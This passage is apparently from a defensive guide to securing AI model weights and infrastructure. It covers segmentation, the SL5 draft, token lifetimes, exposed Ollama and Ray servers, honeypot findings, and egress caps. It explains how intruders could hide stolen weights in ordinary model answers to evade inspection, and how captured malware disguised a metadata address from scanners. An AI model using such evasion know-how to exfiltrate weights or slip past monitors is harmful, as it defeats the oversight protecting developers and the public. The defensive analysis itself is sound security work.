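On a large network, nobody could find all such paths by reading the rules. Suppose 40 groups of machines can contact a mirror, and the mirror can contact 25 other systems. Those 65 rules create 1,000 two-step routes. A computer can find everything reachable from a given starting point by visiting each system and each permitted connection at most once, so the search is fast enough for the company to repeat before every rule change.

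The search finds only possible routes. An intruder still needs a flaw or a misused feature at each step, so the company has to judge which routes matter most. The search also misses any connection that nobody has drawn as an arrow, and firewall rules leave many out. For example, a shared file system connects every zone that mounts it, and a stored token connects the machine that holds it to any system that accepts it. The management network can reach almost everything, and FAI recommends isolating it and treating it as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class of network.

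In this example, the company could close the routes through the mirror by giving the sandboxes their own mirror, removing rule 6, and setting up a separate download server that fetches approved packages and pushes copies to both mirrors. A new search from the sandboxes would then reach only their own mirror, the log server and other sandboxes, provided that the software reading the sandboxes' results is sound. This setup is less convenient, because a job that needs an unapproved package has to wait until somebody approves it.

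Organisations other than AI laboratories also have this problem. GitLab (2026) notes that any system that runs code behind a list of permitted destinations has the same structure, including the machines that automatically build and test ordinary software.

### The SL5 draft: no outside connection at all

Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft proposes a more drastic remedy, the strictest detailed design for an AI environment. Its SL5 network connects to no external network and contains nothing the public can reach. The network is meant for developing, training and internally using models, so a company couldn't serve customers from it.

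Inside this network, the weight enclaves hold only the systems for training, fine-tuning and running the protected models and for studying their inner workings. The enclaves run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, so researchers can't experiment with code where the weights are kept.

In the rest of the SL5 network, staff can run code that hasn't been through full human review, and models can write and run their own experiments in confined environments with few privileges. OpenAI's 2024 design let approved researchers into the weight storage for a limited time, but the SL5 draft keeps all experimentation away from the weights. This separation will probably be hardest on researchers who study models' inner workings, because they need both the weights and a lot of trial and error.

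Signing code doesn't fully solve the problem, because an intruder may be able to combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, even though each step is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and it resembles an indirect route because every step is allowed. They suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that developers could merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together.

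They also want each accelerator to control its own memory, so that an intruder who fully controls the host computer still can't read the weights. Current chips don't fully meet this goal. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

The draft forbids a direct network connection between two weight enclaves, but indirect routes remain because code and requests have to pass between each enclave and the surrounding SL5 network. A path search would find a two-step route from one enclave to another. The signed-code rule and a hardware cap on outgoing data make such a route hard to exploit, but a company that builds an SL5 network should still search it for paths.

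All of this assumes that nobody can walk in and plug in a cable, so the whole SL5 network must be inside rooms that the draft calls Red Zones, whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present. The rooms have no wireless devices, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. The racks that process protected weights have their own shielded enclosures. Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also question whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify such a facility, since government facilities have outside accreditation.

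### Links between sites and the training problem

An SL5 network may span several sites, including offices and data centres in different cities. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in series at each connection, and the two must come from different manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues take this requirement from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". If one product has a flaw, the other's encryption still protects the traffic.

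The benefit depends on how independent the two products are. If each has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both do is 0.25 percent. If both manufacturers use the same cryptographic library, that chance could be close to 5 percent. So the company should check what components the products contain as well as who makes them. Using two encryptors also makes the link less reliable, because if each blocks all traffic when it breaks down, a failure in either one cuts the link. The draft does not settle how to provide backups.

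Weight enclaves face a tighter restriction in that each must fit within one facility. If enclaves at different sites need to exchange more data than the outgoing cap allows, someone has to carry the data on encrypted disks. This is a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites, because the machines must constantly exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, to keep them all working on the same version of the model.

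The main difficulty is how often the sites would need to exchange gradients. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full set of gradients takes up about two terabytes, which a courier can easily carry. But if the cluster normally updates the model every ten seconds, it makes 8,640 updates a day. With one delivery a day, each site would have to train alone for thousands of steps before combining its work with the others'.

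Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule. They mention daily exchange by disk for reinforcement learning, but only as a speculative example. They are unsure whether any long-distance link, even one with several encryptors in a row, can withstand a top-priority state operation. They have asked for evidence either way and might relax the rule if one can. Their draft already allows such links for the rest of the SL5 network, which carries valuable research. The rule for weights is stricter because they think a state would gain much more by breaking in there. A laboratory that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 would be wise to plan for training runs that fit inside a single facility, because it can't add the space and electricity for them at short notice.

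## Controlling what comes in

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can travel once inside. The drug-discovery company also needs to control the ways in, and it has six main ones to watch:

| Way in | Main control | Sign that the control has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractor logins | Hardware keys and company-managed devices | A valid login from a device the company never issued |
| Stolen or leaked credentials | Short lifetimes | A training job's token turns up at an address outside the cluster |
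| Model servers and cluster dashboards | A gateway that checks identity, and no public address | A scan from outside gets an answer |
| VPN and firewall appliances | Fast patching, and little trust in traffic from the appliance | The appliance opens connections that no user requested |
| Software packages and container images | A list of approved versions | A machine runs software that is not on the list |
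| Datasets and model files | Safe formats and disposable workers | A worker starts a command shell or asks for credentials |

### Staff and contractor logins

A one-time code adds little protection against a good phishing site. The attacker copies the company's login page, and when an employee types in a password and code, the fake page passes both to the real one within seconds.

A hardware login key prevents attackers from using a fake site to log in as an employee. It is a small device holding a cryptographic key that never leaves it. At login, the real site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is visiting, and the device signs both. If the employee is on a fake site, the signed address is wrong and the real site rejects the login.

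Hardware keys stop protecting an employee's session after login, because the browser then stores a session token that malware on the laptop can copy. Anthropic therefore combines the keys with session timeouts, checks on the health of each device, and a list of the programs that staff machines may run. It claims only that the list and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware", which is realistic because a skilled intruder can often misuse programs already on the list.

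Contractors need the same controls, but the company may not hear when one of them changes jobs. It should set each contractor's account to expire when the contract ends, so that forgotten accounts close automatically.

Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to model weights. This should stop an intruder who has taken over one account, but only if the approver reads the request. Someone who handles forty requests a day will probably start approving them out of habit, so the company should keep requests rare and look into any approval that took two seconds. Training jobs also read weights thousands of times with no human involved, which is too often for anyone to approve each read. A second person can instead approve any change to the list of jobs allowed to read them.

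### How long a stolen token stays useful

Suppose an intruder gets hold of a token that can read the company's weight store. The newest checkpoint is two terabytes, and the intruder can download at one gigabit per second, so a full copy takes about four and a half hours. The company notices after ten days and cancels the token. How much the token's lifetime matters depends on how the intruder got it and what it permits:

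| Situation | Token lasts one hour | Token lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder finds it in a log, 30 days after issue | No access | Ten days of access |
| The intruder copies it from a laptop, 20 minutes after issue | 40 minutes, enough for 15 percent of the checkpoint | Ten days, enough for everything in the store |
| The intruder controls the machine that renews it | Ten days, with a new token every hour | Ten days |
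| The token can create new accounts | Lasting access within minutes | Lasting access within minutes |

If the company never noticed, the year-long token from the log would work for another 335 days.

A short token lifetime helps most against leaks, where a token ends up in a log, a code repository or a chat message and somebody finds it later. It helps much less against an intruder who stays on the machine. Someone who could steal one fresh token a day, with 40 minutes left on each, would have the whole checkpoint within a week. At ten gigabits per second, the full copy takes only 27 minutes, so even the one-hour token lasts long enough and the company also needs to limit outgoing data. The 40-minute figure assumes that the storage server keeps checking the token during a download, but some servers check it only at the start.

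To use short-lived tokens, the company needs an identity service that recognises each job, issues its token and renews it while the job runs. A three-week training run would need about 500 renewals, and the run may stop if the identity service fails. The company can guard against this by running a spare identity service and renewing tokens well before they expire. This is a better safeguard than giving important jobs a permanent token, as engineers will be tempted to do, because those jobs have access to the weights.

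### Counting exposed model servers

Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, it has no login and accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the owner can change one setting to open it to the whole network. According to *InferD*, Ollama's documentation recommends that change for sharing a server among several users. If no firewall blocks outside connections, the server is then open to the internet.

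The count of 320,102 public services mentioned earlier comes from *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* by Hou, Han and colleagues (2026). In April 2025 they searched for 15 kinds of AI software on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. They checked samples by hand and found that 2.8 percent of the results were wrong. Ollama accounted for 155,423 services, almost half the total. More than 40 percent of all the services used unencrypted connections.

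Hou and colleagues then sent harmless requests, without logging in, to a random sample of each kind. At most 14 percent of the Ollama services returned details of their models. So the number of services that respond without a login is probably well below the number a search engine lists.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, tracked Ollama servers for 293 days and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. The scanners saw 36 percent of them only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations, and that number is the better estimate of how many servers an attacker can count on finding. Over 48 percent of all hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model trigger other software, so a stranger who can send prompts to one of them may be able to do more than generate text.

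Hou and colleagues found 365 exposed services for Ray, the framework whose dashboard has no login. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes the security firm Oligo's November 2025 count of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. Hou and colleagues searched for only one component, Ray Serve, on one port, so most of the gap probably comes from the search terms, and neither figure is a sound basis for estimating growth.

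A count of services can also overstate the number of organisations running them. In the FOFA data, 6,206 services shared a single domain, nellasushi.es, and two network addresses. They included about a fifth of the servers running ComfyUI, a tool for building image-generation workflows.

The scans also reveal little about who owns the hosts. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent of hosts, and Hou and colleagues couldn't separate companies from hobbyists. The newer internet address system, IPv6, is too large to search exhaustively. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one exposed Ollama server among the routers and gateways it examined, but warns against concluding that exposure is negligible elsewhere on IPv6.

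These scans start from the public internet, so they miss a dashboard that has no public address but is reachable from every staff laptop and sandbox. This is their biggest gap for an AI company. The company can find such systems by running the same kind of scan itself, from outside and then from within each zone.

### What attackers do when they find one

Researchers have set up honeypots, decoy systems with no real use, to record what visitors try. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four fake Ollama servers for 84 days, two in a Frankfurt cloud data centre and two on a university network. The servers logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

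About 79 percent of the requests were only for the software version or the list of models. Much of the rest tested whether the model worked, with arithmetic questions such as seven times eight. A small share were plainly hostile. Some visitors tried to make the server read files containing cloud credentials and login keys, and others submitted code for mining cryptocurrency. In 27 requests, visitors tried to instruct the model to ask its users for a Bitcoin donation.

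The single decoy server in *InferD* received its first probes within hours, although nobody had advertised it. Over eight weeks it logged 24,192 requests, and 601 of them, from three addresses, carried a program for stealing credentials. The senders were abusing a feature of LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many models. The feature tests a connection by starting a program that the caller chooses.

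If the code had run, it would have searched every process on the machine for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. It would then have obtained the machine's cloud identity and used it to open the company's secret stores. A second version appeared three days later that also supported Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes. It would have sent its findings back inside the server's normal reply, so a monitor looking for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

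Neither honeypot ran a real model, so a careful attacker could have spotted the fake with one difficult question and left. The results describe automated, opportunistic attacks far better than state operations. A single decoy also misses a lot, since 65 percent of the addresses in the study by Elzer and colleagues contacted only one of the four servers.

Attacks on Ray clusters show what intruders can do once inside. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that turned exposed clusters into a self-spreading network of hijacked machines. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) adds that the intruders spread from machine to machine using Ray's own job-scheduling features. They mined cryptocurrency, stole data and flooded websites with traffic, while keeping processor use below 60 percent to avoid notice. Intruders can also use stolen computing power to run AI. *Google Finds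 Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, September 2026) reports Google's finding that China-linked hackers were doing this inside their victims' cloud accounts.

The basic defence takes little effort. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* advises operators to restrict model servers to local connections where possible, keep their usual ports closed to the internet, and put remote access behind a VPN or a proxy that checks logins.

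### VPN and firewall appliances

A virtual private network, or VPN, gives remote staff an encrypted connection into the company's network. Moving the model server behind a VPN hides it from public scans but makes the VPN appliance a more valuable target. The appliance has to accept connections from users before authenticating them, and it handles the credentials of everyone who logs in. Its owner often can't install detection software on it.

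MITRE, a US research organisation, disclosed in April 2024 that intruders had entered one of its research networks through zero-days in an Ivanti VPN appliance. They got past multi-factor login by hijacking sessions that users had already opened, which hardware keys wouldn't necessarily have prevented. They then used a stolen administrator account to move deeper into the network.

The company should install patches for these appliances within days, or within hours if attacks have begun, and keep their administration pages off the internet. Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so after a zero-day the company should also inspect the appliance and replace the credentials that passed through it.

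The company should also plan for its VPN appliance to be compromised. If VPN connections lead only to a gateway that checks identity and device again, rather than straight to the research network, an intruder who controls the appliance still has to get past the gateway to reach the researchers' machines. Staff also need a second way to connect, or the company will hesitate to unplug a compromised appliance.

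### Software packages and container images

A training job may install hundreds of packages, most of them written by people the company has never heard of. Any of these packages can run code with the job's permissions. A container image, the bundle of files a container starts from, can bring in many more packages at once.

The separate download server described earlier should fetch only approved versions and identify each by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Names and version labels aren't enough, because an image labelled "latest" can have different contents tomorrow and the job will install them without warning. Waiting a week or two before approving a new release also helps, since other users often discover a malicious package within days. Urgent security fixes need a way around the delay.

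Anthropic verifies packages and uses a build process that signs its output. Signatures stop someone from swapping a file after the build, but they don't help if an intruder has reached the build itself. In December 2024, attackers got into the automated build of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library, and its official releases installed a cryptocurrency miner. After the maintainers removed those releases, the attackers published more using an old access token that nobody had cancelled. The token would no longer have worked if it had been set to expire after an hour.

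### Why datasets and model files can be dangerous

An AI platform has to open uploaded files, convert them, and often run them, whereas most websites that accept uploads only store files and show them to people. Many of the formats and tools AI platforms use come from research groups whose members trusted one another's files, and some execute code by design.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the best-known case of a file format that can run code when a file is opened. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. Opening a downloaded model in this format therefore runs whatever code its author put there.

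Datasets can also make a platform run code. Some come with a loading script, a small program that tells the platform how to read the data. Others have configuration files with templates, which the platform fills in by evaluating short expressions. A badly built template system will evaluate an attacker's expressions too. An intruder used both methods to enter Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

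The drug-discovery company accepts research files from its customers, so it has this problem every day. It should add its defences in this order.

The company should begin by accepting only safe formats. The safetensors format, for example, stores a model as plain arrays of numbers with a description of their names and shapes, and has no place for instructions. The company should also disable loading scripts and ask customers for plain tables. These steps remove code that a format is designed to run, but the software that reads the file may still have bugs. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes one in Ollama's loader for GGUF, a common format for model files. A crafted file gives false sizes for its contents, so Ollama reads past the end of the file's data and may reveal other data in memory.

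The company should therefore assume that opening some file will eventually let an intruder take over the machine. It should open each customer's files on a disposable worker, a small virtual machine that it deletes afterwards. The worker needs no standing credentials. Another system can send it the file and collect the result, so the worker never has to log in to storage. An intruder who takes over the worker gets one customer's file, which that customer already had, and a machine that will soon be deleted.

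Cloud machines need a further step because they can often get credentials on request. A cloud provider typically runs a metadata service at a fixed address, where any program on a virtual machine can request credentials for the machine's cloud identity. Visitors to the fake Ollama servers tried to reach this address, and the program that *InferD* captured would have used it too. Amazon has a newer version of the service that requires callers to get a session token first. This helps when an attacker can only trick a server into fetching a web address, but not once the attacker's code is running on the machine. The captured program could use either version. The company should block the address using a control outside the worker and give the worker's machine no cloud permissions.

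Finally, the results should stay in quarantine until they pass the kind of checks that the SL5 draft requires for outside data. Quarantine comes last because it depends on recognising harmful files, which attackers try to disguise. The captured program, for instance, assembled the metadata address from a number while running instead of storing it as text, probably to get past scanners that search for it. The other three defences work even if nobody has seen the attack before.

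### What official guidance covers

Government agencies have published advice on most of these routes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA led work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), which tell developers to treat third-party model files as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and allied agencies, adds that organisations should inspect imported models in a secure development zone before running them on the main network.

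Guidance on the other routes is much less specific to AI. The NSA document recommends phishing-resistant login, patching and firewalls, which apply equally to other industries. NIST's digital identity guidelines cover hardware keys in detail, and at their highest level require a key that nobody can export, but they were not written for training jobs. RAND's table of controls for model weights calls for restricting access by role, segmenting systems and scanning for flaws, but doesn't specify how long a job's token should last or how quickly to patch.

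Datasets are the most important gap. *AI Data Security* (2025), another joint guide from the NSA, CISA and their partners, focuses on data that could corrupt a model, and recommends signatures and records of where data came from. Those measures do little to stop a file from taking over the machine that reads it if the file comes from a real customer and arrives unaltered.

A company can therefore follow the official advice closely and still have to choose its own token lifetimes, patching deadlines and rules for processing workers. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted want technical standards that set measurable baselines for AI security. Until those exist, the company should write down its own numbers so an auditor can check whether it follows them.

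## Limiting what can leave

Controls on logins, packages and uploaded files will sometimes fail. An intruder who gets past these controls and can read the model weights still has to move them out, and the weights of a large model are terabytes in size. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a zone in a given time, slows the theft, giving the company time to notice and stop it.

### Why size helps the defender

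The weights of a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters come to 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The time a thief needs to copy them depends on the cap and on whether the thief can compress them first. The last column below uses the 32-fold compression that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumed in its model of such a theft.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full copy | Copy compressed 32-fold |
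|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.3 days | 2.5 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 33 days | 25 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 333 days | 10 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 9 years | 104 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 91 years | 2.9 years |

Ten megabits per second is about the bandwidth of two high-definition video streams. With that cap, a company that usually finds intruders within a week would stop the theft of a full copy weeks before it finished, but would be several days too late to stop the theft of the compressed copy.

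These times assume that the thief has the whole connection, but customers use it too, and a thief who crowded them out would set off complaints within minutes. The cap has to leave room for the busiest hour, so there is spare capacity for most of the day. If the busiest hour needs twice the average, a patient thief can use about half the cap without delaying anyone, which only doubles the times in the table.

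The cap also has to apply to the zone's total outbound traffic. Suppose a company limits each of its 10,000 servers to 10 Mbit/s and an intruder controls all of them. If each server sends a different piece of the model, the intruder can copy the whole model out in under five minutes.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic introduced what it called "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, as part of its ASL-3 protections. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic described most of its other new measures as established practice elsewhere, but considered the egress controls more unusual and experimental.

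Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the company's systems. It reported that setting limits already helped its staff detect and respond to intrusions, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why. It also saw the limits as preparation for isolated networks, in case those became necessary.

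Later reports are vaguer about Anthropic's progress. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the egress controls first among ten notable measures, but claims only that they make theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, found egress limits still on the list six months later. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six. It has published no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits are low enough to achieve what it hoped for in 2025.

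An egress limit slows only the traffic that crosses the boundary where it is set. An intruder with a stolen cloud credential might not need to cross that boundary, because a cloud provider can copy a file from one customer's storage to another's inside its own network. Two other measures on the February list address this gap. Anthropic blocks its systems from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from an unapproved network, even if the credential is valid.

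The August report also gives reasons to expect more attempts at theft. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic pointed out that stricter customer checks and defences against copying a model through its answers make those routes harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. New computing capacity is also coming online at providers whose security varies. Each new site needs its own limit on outgoing data, and the amounts allowed out add up, because a thief with access to four sites can take a quarter of the model from each.

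### A cap that holds when detection fails

Anthropic's limits give its staff time to notice a theft. The limit in the SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to work even if nobody notices. The draft requires hardware on the boundary of each weight enclave that physically limits the outgoing data rate, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't send data any faster. A company following the draft sets the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that copying the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The draft also requires monitoring and regular tests of whether data can get out, with the hardware cap as the final safeguard if these fail.

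The design depends on the weights being far larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption openly and call for other controls where it doesn't hold.

The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap, but we can estimate one. If a laboratory wants even a 32-fold compressed copy of the 1.8-trillion-parameter model to take two years to send out, it would have to set the cap at about 14 kbit/s. That is enough for roughly 300 words of plain text per second, or 26 million words per day, which could serve about 5,000 employees if each reads 5,000 words of model output per day. So the assumption is quite realistic for a laboratory whose staff use the model as an assistant.

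It is much less realistic for automated research, the situation SL5 is mainly meant for. If an AI agent writes 30 words per second, ten agents would fill the connection. The agents also can't do all their work inside the enclave, because only reviewed and signed code may run there. The programs they write have to cross the boundary before they can run.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The laboratory can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's private reasoning from its answers, and combine results before sending them out. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code. This last option would save the most bandwidth but lose some of the benefit of the better model.

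A small company may find it easier than a large one to cap its outgoing traffic. Suppose the drug-discovery company, with its two-terabyte model, has 5,000 customers who each receive ten pages of text per day. That averages only 14 kbit/s, so a cap of 100 kbit/s would leave plenty of room for busy hours. At that rate, sending out a full copy of the model would take five years, and sending out a copy compressed 32-fold would take 58 days. A service with 100 million such customers would need 278 Mbit/s on average, though its model may be only a little larger.

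The company should put this cap around the machines that hold the weights. A cap at the outer perimeter would have to be thousands of times higher to allow for video calls, backups and software downloads. When the company needs to move the model, for instance to a new hosting provider, it should use a separate route that is normally closed and that two people have to open. This is more complicated than raising the cap for a day, but an intruder could be waiting for the cap to be raised.

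### Theft through ordinary answers

A thief can send the weights out in pieces that look like normal traffic. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who controls the servers that answer customers' requests. In their scenario, the company limits outgoing traffic to what its customers need and inspects it so that only normal-looking answers can leave. The intruder hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that an accomplice has set up.

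The time this takes, in days, is:

days = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (bits per user per day × accounts × hidden share)

If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the chance that the theft succeeds is (1 − p)^days. Brown and colleagues chose these values for a service that produces only text:

| Input | Value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2.88 × 10^13 bits | 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, a model similar to GPT-4 |
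| Compression ratio | 1/32 | An extreme level for their method |
| Bits per user per day | 240,000 | Ten pages of 500 words |
| Accounts | 200,000 | 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, above which they expect the company to notice |
| Hidden share | 0.1 | Close to the most that earlier research achieved in text |
| Daily chance of detection, p | 0.001 | A guess that depends heavily on the situation |

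With these values, the thief receives 4.8 billion bits per day. Stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and have about a 0.2 percent chance of success. Compressing them 32-fold would cut the time to about 188 days and raise the chance to 83 percent.

The hidden data amounts to 0.02 percent of the service's text, so a cap on total traffic would never stop it. The cap is still useful because it rules out sending the weights openly at full speed. What happens after that depends mostly on how soon the company notices, and a daily chance of 0.1 percent is very pessimistic. It means that the company would take 1,000 days on average to discover an intruder who controls its servers and runs 200,000 fake accounts. Keeping the other inputs the same, the chance of a successful theft changes like this:

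| Daily chance of detection | Uncompressed (6,000 days) | 8-fold (750 days) | 16-fold (375 days) | 32-fold (188 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 47 percent | 69 percent | 83 percent |
| 0.5 percent | Almost none | 2 percent | 15 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 percent | Almost none | 0.05 percent | 2 percent | 15 percent |

Reducing the thief's accounts to 20,000 has about the same effect as making detection ten times better. Stealing the compressed weights would then take 1,875 days and succeed 15 percent of the time. Checks on new customers therefore also help protect the weights, by limiting how many accounts a thief can open.

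Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some things that would help the defender. The chance of detection stays the same however active the thief is, although 200,000 accounts are surely easier to notice than 2,000. The model also leaves out the computing work of compressing the weights on the company's own machines, which somebody might spot. But they assume that the company inspects its traffic and keeps its capacity close to what customers need. A company that does neither is in a worse position than the one they modeled.

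### How much of the model survives compression

The 83 percent figure is only alarming if the compressed model still works. A company that compresses a model for its customers needs the result to run quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training afterwards. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent:

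| Model | Compression | Accuracy after repair | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (originally 56.5 percent) | 8-fold | 55.5 percent | 1.0 |
| | 14-fold | 54.9 percent | 1.6 |
| | 28-fold | 48.4 percent | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (originally 70.5 percent) | 5-fold | 65.5 percent | 5.0 |
| | 7-fold | 61.2 percent | 9.3 |
| | 11-fold | 48.5 percent | 22.0 |

The larger model lost more, but it got much less repair training, 50 million tokens compared with a billion for the smaller one. Even that billion was only about 0.01 percent of the smaller model's original training data. A thief with the resources to steal a frontier model could presumably repair it properly.

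None of these tests reached 32-fold compression, and in the nearest one the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The paper's abstract claims compression of 16-fold to 100-fold with "minimal trade-offs", and the paper elsewhere suggests 160-fold for a 70-billion-parameter model. The higher figures are based on how closely the restored weights match the originals. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations on the 70-billion-parameter model. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so 32-fold may well be possible for a frontier model, but they haven't shown that a copy compressed that much could still do difficult work like long programming tasks.

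The starting size also matters because companies often serve models at half or a quarter of their 16-bit size to save money. A model already stored at 4 bits per parameter needs only another eightfold compression to reach 1/32 of its 16-bit size, so the transfer times for uncompressed weights overstate how long an attacker would need. A company should probably plan for a stolen copy at 1/32 of the 16-bit size and not rely on it being larger.

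Besides a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights, Brown and colleagues tried two ways to change the model itself. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would at best lengthen a 188-day theft to about 206 days. They had better results with a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute, and they could still read it without errors after further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The watermark can help the company work out which server stolen weights came from, but it doesn't stop them from leaving.

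### Checking that answers came from the model

A company can reduce the hidden share directly by checking whether its model would have written the answers its servers send out. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the weights, the conversation and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

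Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built a check on this principle:

1. The gateway between the servers and the customers records every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate server, which the intruder doesn't control, picks some of these records at random and runs the same model over them.
3. The separate server scores each token by how likely an honest server was to pick it.
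4. Security staff investigate when too many tokens are improbable.

The check can't require an exact match, because rounding varies slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order changes with how busy the server is. In the experiments, these small differences left more than one plausible choice for about 2 percent of tokens. An intruder can hide data undetected only in the choices that the check would accept.

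Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity to hide stolen data. This is an upper bound for any hiding method, and they expect real thefts to achieve less. They describe this limit as a more than 200-fold slowdown. If a service sends out a terabyte of text per day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one.

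That comparison is with an intruder who could fill every answer entirely with stolen data. Such answers would look like gibberish, and much simpler filters would catch them. Brown and colleagues assumed a hidden share of 10 percent. Reducing it to 0.5 percent would slow the theft 20-fold, stretching their 188 days to about 3,750 and lowering the chance of success from 83 percent to about 2 percent. This estimate is rough because the two papers measure capacity somewhat differently, but the improvement is still large.

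Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. In a 500-token answer, a 1 percent rate would wrongly flag about five tokens, while a 0.01 percent rate would wrongly flag about one token in every 20 answers. Either way, a company can't block an answer because of one odd token and has to add up the scores by customer, by server or over time. Rinberg and colleagues leave this choice to the company, because a thief might spread the data over many accounts or concentrate it in a few.

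The check takes fairly little compute. The second server already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens together, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating them one by one. It also needs to check only a small sample. A terabyte of text per day is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1 percent of them carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02 percent, would contain about 1,000 that did.

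The guarantee holds only if the records and the checking server are trustworthy, the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will pick, and no other channel is open, including the timing of the answers. The experiments used ordinary prompts, and a thief could look for prompts that leave the model with more plausible choices. The checking server holds its own copy of the weights, so it needs the same protection as the servers it checks.

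The main drawback for customers is less privacy, because the gateway must keep their requests and answers at least until the check is done. Some business customers choose a service because it promises to store nothing. A company could select the sample within minutes and delete the rest, which would leave far less data at risk than keeping everything for a month.

Anthropic is already trying the idea. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that a prototype on its production systems checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said what share of traffic the prototype checks or how much hidden data could still get through.

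### Making legitimate text smaller

If customers' answers take up less space, the company can lower the cap without cutting anyone off. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far text from a language model can shrink when the sender and the receiver share a smaller model that predicts much of it. For the service with 100 million text users, their results would reduce the average traffic roughly as follows:

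| Treatment of the answer | Size compared with the original | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 278 Mbit/s |
| Ordinary file compression | About 33 percent | 92 Mbit/s |
| Compression with a shared model, same words | 7.3 percent | 20 Mbit/s |
| The same, using the most compressible of ten answers | 6.3 percent | 18 Mbit/s |
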